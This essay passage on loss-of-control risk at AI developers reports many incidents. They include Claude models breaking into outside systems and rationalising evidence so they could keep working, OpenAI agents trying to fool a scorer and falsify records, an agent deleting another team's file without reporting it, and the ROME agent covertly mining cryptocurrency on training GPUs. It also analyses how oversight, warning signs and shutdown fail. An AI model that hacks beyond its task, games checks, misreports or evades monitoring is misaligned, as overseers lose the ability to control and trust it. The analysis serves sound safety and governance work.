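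Reviewers who could block a programmer's work until they approved it did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This would be awkward in a data center because it fixes neglected checks by giving one agent power over everyone's work.

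The study covered only Claude models and put them in a situation where some failure was certain. But the agents were all cooperating, so a group of AI overseers could evidently neglect its duties even if none of them were disloyal.

Bad behavior can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This makes record-keeping a dilemma, because agents that can read a shared log of rejected work may learn how to cheat from each cheat that a monitor catches.

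Outside evaluators don't share the company's incentives, but they need its permission to investigate. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack for METR. Even if all three had worked every day, each would have had to read nearly 3,900 of the agents' messages and files a day to see them all. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation would cover. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, once to answer questions about the data and once to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

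METR has an agreement for broader access to investigate the Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks. Such investigators can tell the public what they find, but they can't remove an AI's permissions. Other evaluators can test only the models they have access to. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, so a group that tests only public releases could not test it.

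### Whether the AI's aims conflict with the developer's

Anthropic's safety arguments rely partly on the claim, made in its February *Risk Report* (2026), that its models have "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals", only limited misalignment that depends on context. In a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic considered eight ways a model could do serious harm, including the unauthorized internal copies that it also listed for Mythos Preview. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

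Some of the evidence about AI systems' aims comes from testing whether they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The security startup Gray Swan publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a cheating test of 20 models. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent in the tests had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

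An agent that cheated on 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Real work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the tests do, but UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own figures on cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. An agent that cheats like this has a small conflict of aims with its user, because it puts finishing the task above what the user wants. It has no evident use for the storage system once the task is over.

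The Claude break-ins did more damage. Anthropic had asked each model to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computers, without specifying which systems it could attack. The seven runs each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database.

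Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 clearly said so about roughly 1% of them. It seems to have been able to recognize the evidence but to have interpreted it in whatever way let it continue working.

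In another experiment, researchers replayed the attack and added a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns had passed since the reminder. When the researchers stated that a computer was real, the model always abandoned its planned route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated computer instead. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and treated the attack as authorized. In replays it acted against the company 69% of the time, but never after a note that access was prohibited.

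These results suggest recklessness more than a plan to take control. A model with such a plan would need to pursue it across tasks and continue after someone objected. Anthropic found that each model worked alone and didn't try to hide what it had done, and it found no aims beyond the exercise. But seven runs that stayed on task can't rule out other aims that a model would pursue only when it had a better chance of success. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic calls this effect small, but it suggests that the model was less candid with its overseers.

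Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates probably overstate how often the models would do severe harm in ordinary use, because the AI controlling the simulation was trying to provoke misbehavior. The models did severe harm only when they had written that some or all of the situation was fake, which was true.

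Two other cases limit how widely the reassuring findings apply. Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test where the British institute had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents from both companies acted deceptively in the British tests. Anthropic's finding that its models hid nothing does not cover the British incident.

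The other case is the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated and looked for ways to falsify records. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the program that scored their test so they could fool it. They resemble Cotra's Alex more than Agent-4, since Alex seizes a data center to control its own score. But Alex cares about its score for as long as the data center exists, while nothing METR reported suggests that the OpenAI agents had goals extending beyond the test.

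Training can make such attacks more likely. Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of them carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs. A developer that accidentally rewards cheating during training could therefore produce a model that also carries out such attacks.

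Anthropic had also tried training Mythos 5 on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The company released a version trained without these exercises, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers the choice a mistake. A company may therefore release a model with worse aims than the company knows how to give it.

### Whether people could switch it off

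A person at a power switch can stop the AI only if the switch works without the cluster's own software, the person has the authority to use it, and someone notices the problem before copies of the AI are running elsewhere. Anthropic found its January incident seven months after it happened, when a shutdown would have come too late.

Stop controls can fail even when the AI tries to stop. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise because it could no longer finish. Anthropic's command for ending the exercise didn't work because of a misconfiguration, and nobody had discovered the failure. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into another organization's system.

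A working switch may also be too expensive to use. Let *q* be the probability that an AI is working against its developer, *H* the harm if the company leaves such an AI in charge, and *S* the cost of switching it off. On a simple calculation, the company should switch it off when *qH* is greater than *S*, or

*q* > *S*/*H*.

Suppose *H* is $20 billion. In the first year, experienced staff can take over the cluster, so a shutdown costs $1 billion and is worthwhile if *q* is above 5%. Two years later, most of those people have left and the AI has rebuilt the software to suit itself. A shutdown now costs $8 billion, and the threshold is 40%. Evidence that puts *q* between 5% and 40% would have justified a shutdown in the first year but no longer does, although the company's rights haven't changed. If the AI also administers the logs, it can keep the company's estimate of *q* low.

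If the harm were a permanent loss of control, almost any expense to prevent it would be justified. But executives may count only what their own company stands to lose, and they may doubt that this outcome is possible.

When operators switch off Google's cooling AI, the plant returns to its ordinary control rules. A cluster would need a similar fallback, such as older scheduling software and people who have used it recently. A developer could test whether it has one by running the cluster without the AI for one day every three months. Even if no useful work got done that day, the company would lose only about 1% of its working time, and it would learn how disruptive a shutdown is. The developer could also remove the AI's permissions while leaving the machines running. This is much less disruptive than cutting the power, but it works only if a separate administrator controls the permissions.

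### Buterin's case for the defenders

An AI that kept control of a cluster would still have to contend with people outside it. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that these defenders would be much less helpless than the AI 2027 scenario assumes. He expects powerful AI later than 2027 but sets that disagreement aside. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same, even though cancer and aging are cured by 2029.

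He takes the biological attack in the race ending as an example. Better ventilation and air filters might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant tests that tell people when to isolate by 3, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. Together they would reduce it by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The defenses wouldn't have to be perfect. An AI that already has a powerful position might decide against an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

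Buterin is similarly hopeful about hacking. He expects that once everyone has AI that is excellent at finding bugs, programmers will remove nearly all of them from critical software before releasing it. This would help the outside world more than the AI developer, because flawless software keeps out intruders, but an AI that administers the developer's cluster already has access. It can misuse the permissions it was given without exploiting any bugs.

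His preconditions apply more directly to a data center. He assumes that local authorities outside the leading AI's control provide physical security, that the AI can't immediately hack everybody's defenses, and that it doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. At a data center, people independent of the AI would have to guard the building and its power supply. They would need equipment that the AI couldn't disable and some way of learning that they should act.

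Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that real events would probably be messier than his scenario and that a friendly rival AI could defeat any particular attack. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. In the scenario's race ending, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added in the discussion that AI would also develop the defenses. If the best AIs were all on the same side, they could fail to develop defenses against themselves, or develop poor ones.

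Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead could be decisive. Davidson disagreed, arguing that an AI would need years to build the factories and machines for a takeover, which would give a slightly weaker rival time to respond. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But at least one of these companies would also need an aligned AI, and Kokotajlo thinks the extra work of aligning one would put a company more than three months behind. Demski pointed out that companies train their models with similar methods and data, so their AIs might share the same faults.

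Davidson also suggested that a worried developer could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI left out a very good idea that the experts had found, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubted that the developer's staff could act on such evidence. He argued that the public doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, but people can't agree on whether the company is behaving badly or just differently from how they would like, and that OpenBrain's employees would have the same trouble with Agent-5.

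Lukas Finnveden replied that OpenBrain's staff have much more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI, and could make a real difference if they all wanted these defenses. Kokotajlo conceded this for a company where everyone distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted it completely and only a few junior employees were afraid.

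## The warning signs the scenarios predict

In *AI 2027*, the committee that oversees OpenBrain trusts Agent-5 partly because it decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. To change the committee's mind, an employee would need a warning sign, meaning an observable event that is more likely if a scenario is coming true than if it is not. Many events that fit a scenario are not warning signs. For example, the scenarios predict that developers will buy more chips, but developers would also do this if AI were going to stay firmly under human control.

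### How much a sign is worth

Imagine 100 AI developers, and assume that a scenario is coming true at 10 of them. Some sign appears in 60% of cases where the scenario is coming true and in 20% of cases where it is not. (The numbers are invented.) The sign then appears at 6 of the 10 developers in trouble and at 18 of the other 90. Someone who gave the scenario a 10% chance at a particular developer, and then saw the sign there, should raise the probability to

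0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06/0.24 = 25%.

If the sign does not appear, the developer is one of the remaining 76, of which 4 are in trouble, and the probability falls to

0.04/0.76 ≈ 5%.

So a sign that is three times as common in the bad case is still a false alarm three times out of four, which leaves a 25% chance that the bad case is real. Whether that is enough to act on depends on what would be lost by acting. In the earlier shutdown example, a 25% chance would have justified switching off the AI in the first year, when the threshold was 5%, but not two years later, when it was 40%.

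A second, equally strong sign would raise the probability from 25% to 50%, and a third to 75%, if the signs were independent, but they seldom are. A company in a hurry will probably give its AI more permissions and also cut back on human review. If the cutback follows 90% of the time in the bad case and 80% of the time in the harmless one, seeing it too raises the probability only from 25% to 27%.

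### Six groups of signs

The table groups the signs that the scenarios predict. The timings come from *AI 2027* where it gives dates, and are otherwise rough judgments.

| Sign | Where it appears | Who could see it | How early | Other causes | Observed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster internal research | *AI 2027*, U3, Ball | Staff and embedded evaluators; outsiders later, from released models | About a year and a half before Agent-4 runs cybersecurity | More computing power; training aimed at benchmarks | Yes, at Anthropic |
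| Wider AI privileges | *AI 2027*, Christiano | Security staff and auditors | Months before, if someone tracks permissions | Saving time; faster defense against intruders | Partly: agents at Amazon and Anthropic had more access than intended |
| Less human review | *AI 2027*, Alex, Christiano | Reviewers and their managers | Months before | AI reviewers that really are better | Partly: AI seems to do most code review at Anthropic |
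| Unexplained computing use | U3, Sable | Whoever accounts for computing time; cloud providers | Perhaps only once the AI has some control | Bugs, intruders, employees' private jobs | Yes, in training by an Alibaba-linked team |
| Deception or sabotage | *AI 2027*, Alex, Sable | Safety researchers; investigators whom the developer lets in | From months before to too late | False alarms; cheating with no further aim | Cheating and attempts to fake records, yes; sabotaged safety research, not in the 2026 incidents |
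| Growing secrecy | *AI 2027* | Staff; outsiders notice only that information is missing | Eight months before Agent-4 runs cybersecurity | Fear of spies, rivals or misuse | Mixed |

Research speeds up early in the scenarios, but this is weak evidence that developers have lost control of the AI, because a perfectly obedient AI would speed up research too. The speedup is mainly useful for estimating how much time is left to look for the other signs.

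A manager could see that human review is about to decline by measuring the backlog of unchecked AI work, which is easy to do. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account of April 2027, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. If "several" means four, three months of Agent-3's work takes a year to check, and at the end of those three months the reviewers still have nine months of checking left. The company then has to slow the AI down, hire many more reviewers or stop checking most of the work. The backlog may have an innocent cause, but a company that responds by checking less has lost a safeguard either way.

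Unexplained computing use is harder to notice. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that operates when nobody has allowed it or knows about it. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the companies' own agents could have launched a very small one and had a reason to do so. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going once the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

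An active investigation starts only if someone suspects something, and routine accounting might not give anyone a reason to. Sable used 200,000 GPUs on its first night. An accounting error of 1% on a cluster of that size amounts to 2,000 GPUs, which is how many Sable ran on after its escape.

Secrecy begins at OpenBrain in January 2027, when the company decides not to release Agent-2 and tells only the immediate team, company leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials what the model can do. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the British government's AI institute before deployment. But it defined deployment as external release, so the institute learns nothing about models that the company uses only internally. Anyone negotiating such a promise today could ask for a definition that includes internal use.

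The evidence of actual secrecy is mixed. METR had access to four companies' internal models, which outsiders had not had before, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where its report noted it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no payment and agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer, according to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). OpenAI had the right to redact their account, but they stated that it had cut nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's autumn study of Anthropic's research pace suggest secrecy, though ordinary competition is enough to explain them.

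### The ROME agent

The clearest public example of unexplained computing use comes from ROME, an AI agent that an Alibaba-linked team trained to write software and do other work on a computer. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

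The team first suspected faulty network settings or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times in several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, the unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused this traffic. It had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training, although nobody had asked it to and its tasks did not require it.

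An ordinary intruder is an unlikely explanation, since one would have had no reason to be active only during those episodes. A trap in the agent's working materials is harder to rule out. The team built many training tasks from public code, and someone could have planted a file there that misled the agent without appearing in its instructions. The team later created tasks containing such traps to teach the agent to resist them, but it did not blame the original incident on one.

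Faulty network settings could explain how the traffic got out, but not why the agent produced it. The team's own software was supposed to restrict each agent's network access, and the team recommends that software elsewhere in the report for its strong isolation.

An accident of training fits the facts best. Reinforcement learning tends to strengthen everything an agent did in a successful episode, including steps that didn't contribute to the success. ROME trained on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, so an oddity that occurred once in 100,000 attempts would have turned up about ten times. An accident would also explain the irregular timing. Pure chance would rarely produce the several coherent steps that mining takes, but a language model could have learned them from text about mining.

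The team called the incidents "instrumental side effects", which is puzzling because an instrumental action is a means to an end and a side effect is not. If ROME had been acquiring money or computing power for some further purpose, one would expect it to have used them. The team reports no such use, and its account omits the logs and the number of episodes, so outsiders cannot check any of these explanations. The incidents are good evidence that an agent can divert its developer's chips without being told to, but weak evidence for a plan like U3's.

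How the team found out matters at least as much for data centers. The behavior happened during training, although Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* states that it was not seen at that stage. The first alert came from a firewall that the cloud provider managed, not from the team's charts of training progress. If the agent had also administered the firewall, the team might have had only those charts to rely on.

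ROME's abilities were also fairly modest. It solved 57.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and 24.7% on a harder test of work at a command line. An agent with U3's abilities and aims would have had good reason to avoid setting off an alarm. Weak agents may therefore give the most useful warnings, as long as someone passes those warnings on. The team described the incident in the training data section of a December 2025 report. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought it to a wider audience in March, more than two months later.

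### When no sign appears

Agent-3 covers up some of its failures, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training continues, but Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Agent-3 may have become either more honest or better at lying. Cotra's Magma faces the same uncertainty when Alex's clumsy early attempts to take control stop.

An AI that is skilled at deception makes the sign weaker evidence. In the example with a 10% starting probability, the sign still appears in 20% of harmless cases, but the AI hides it in some of the harmful ones.

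| Chance of the sign if the scenario is coming true | Probability after the sign appears | Probability after it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no hiding) | 25% | 5% |
| 30% | 14% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 3% | 12% |

If a dishonest AI shows the warning sign 20% of the time, the sign is useless, because honest AIs show it just as often. If the dishonest AI is careful enough to show it only 5% of the time, honest AIs set off more alarms than it does. A clean record would then be slightly suspicious, which also means that an alarm would be reassuring.

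No set of numbers makes both results count in favor of the scenario. Before looking, the observer in the first example expects to see the sign 24% of the time and not to see it 76% of the time. The two possible conclusions, weighted by those chances, have to average out to the starting probability:

0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% ≈ 10%.

If finding deception makes it more likely that an AI is scheming, finding none must make it less likely. Someone who treats both results as proof of scheming, taking a failure to find deception as proof that the AI schemes well, has a theory that no result can test.

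In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and ensures that it never appears. By 2028, the people who warned about AI are mocked, because the disasters they predicted have not happened and they can only repeat arguments that sound like conspiracy theories. They are right in the story, but a real committee could not tell from their arguments alone whether it was hearing from them or from people who would never change their minds.

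OpenBrain's leaders make the opposite mistake. Their quick fixes to Agent-4 make the warning signs disappear, and the leaders conclude that they have reduced the risk. But retraining an AI until a warning sign disappears can move it from the first row of the table to the third without changing its aims. A company can avoid some of this by keeping a few tests out of training, so that an AI can't pass them just because it was trained to.

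Developers can also measure how good their tests are. Researchers train some models to deceive on purpose and find out how many the test catches. If it catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest models, a pass lowers a 10% probability to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2%.

Researchers can test their detection methods on models they have taught to deceive. A skeptic and a believer could then agree on how reliable the methods are before anyone tests the real model. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers ran such experiments and found that their methods could not reliably detect hostility, so Agent-4's good test results should not have reassured anyone. These experiments may still overstate how reliable a method is, because a model that learned to deceive on its own may be harder to catch than one that researchers taught.

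Dated predictions also make a scenario testable, and *AI 2027* contains many. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a reader's scorecard from that April, lists 14 of 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, or 51% in total. It lists another 13 as "emerging", 4 as behind and 9 as not yet testable.

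These results support the scenario's account of how fast AI improves, at least in its early stages, but they are much weaker evidence about its ending. Agent-4 would be just as good at coding if it were loyal, and someone who believed humans would stay in control could have predicted much of the same technical progress. The two views differ in their predictions about what an AI does once it has power over its own monitoring, and those are the predictions an AI could best prevent people from checking.

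### What developers have to report

Governments have started to require some information about how AI developers use their own models internally. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The document must cover risk from the company's internal use of its models, but the company may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

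Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or at another reasonable interval, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Developers must separately report critical safety incidents, which include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone.

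The public will see little of this. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal models public, but lawmakers changed it to require only confidential summaries for the state, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The state's public records law does not apply to the incident reports, according to Plural, a site that tracks legislation. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, in which the figures are anonymized and combined.

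The role of AI systems at a developer can change a lot in three months. In AI 2027, one quarterly summary from OpenBrain could describe Agent-3 as an adviser, and the next could describe Agent-4 guarding the network.

The European Union's rules go into more detail about loss of control. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models are in force, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models.

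The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must write scenarios for it, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. The chapter also counts AI models among the insiders that a company must guard against.

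Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must cover how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with other AI. If OpenBrain had signed the code and sold its smaller version of Agent-3 in Europe in July 2027, officials might have learned that summer how much of its research the company was about to give to AI. Agent-4 would not have needed a report, because OpenBrain kept it for itself and the duty to file begins only with release.

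Incident reports cover unreleased models too. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic took seven months to discover one of the 2026 break-ins, so a five-day limit would not have led to a much earlier report. Latham & Watkins also criticize the code for its unclear criteria for reporting serious incidents.

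Someone has to read these reports, but the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following the latest AI developments. They wanted a team to do this, an AI safety unit expanded to 100 people, and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

### What outsiders would still miss

People outside a developer are best placed to notice agents that leave its network. In October 2026, Tencent admitted that AI agents it was testing had made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defenses of Alibaba's map service, apparently to find out which gate visitors use at a zoo. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that researchers had left a message for the agents and received a reply. Outsiders would have no such opportunity to notice Agent-4, because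 it stays inside OpenBrain's data centers.

Neither law gives the public regular figures on the signs that matter most in that case. An outsider cannot tell whether an AI is allowed to change the access rules on its own cluster, how many of its changes a person has reviewed, or whether any computing time is unaccounted for. In *AI 2027*, the public learns of Agent-4 only from the leaked memo, after the AI has taken over cybersecurity.

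A developer could publish a few of these figures without revealing any research: how many AI accounts can change permissions or logs, what share of privileged changes people check in advance, how much computing time approved jobs do not account for, and how long the developer has been using its best unreleased model. Embedded evaluators could verify the numbers, provided the AI did not maintain the records behind them.
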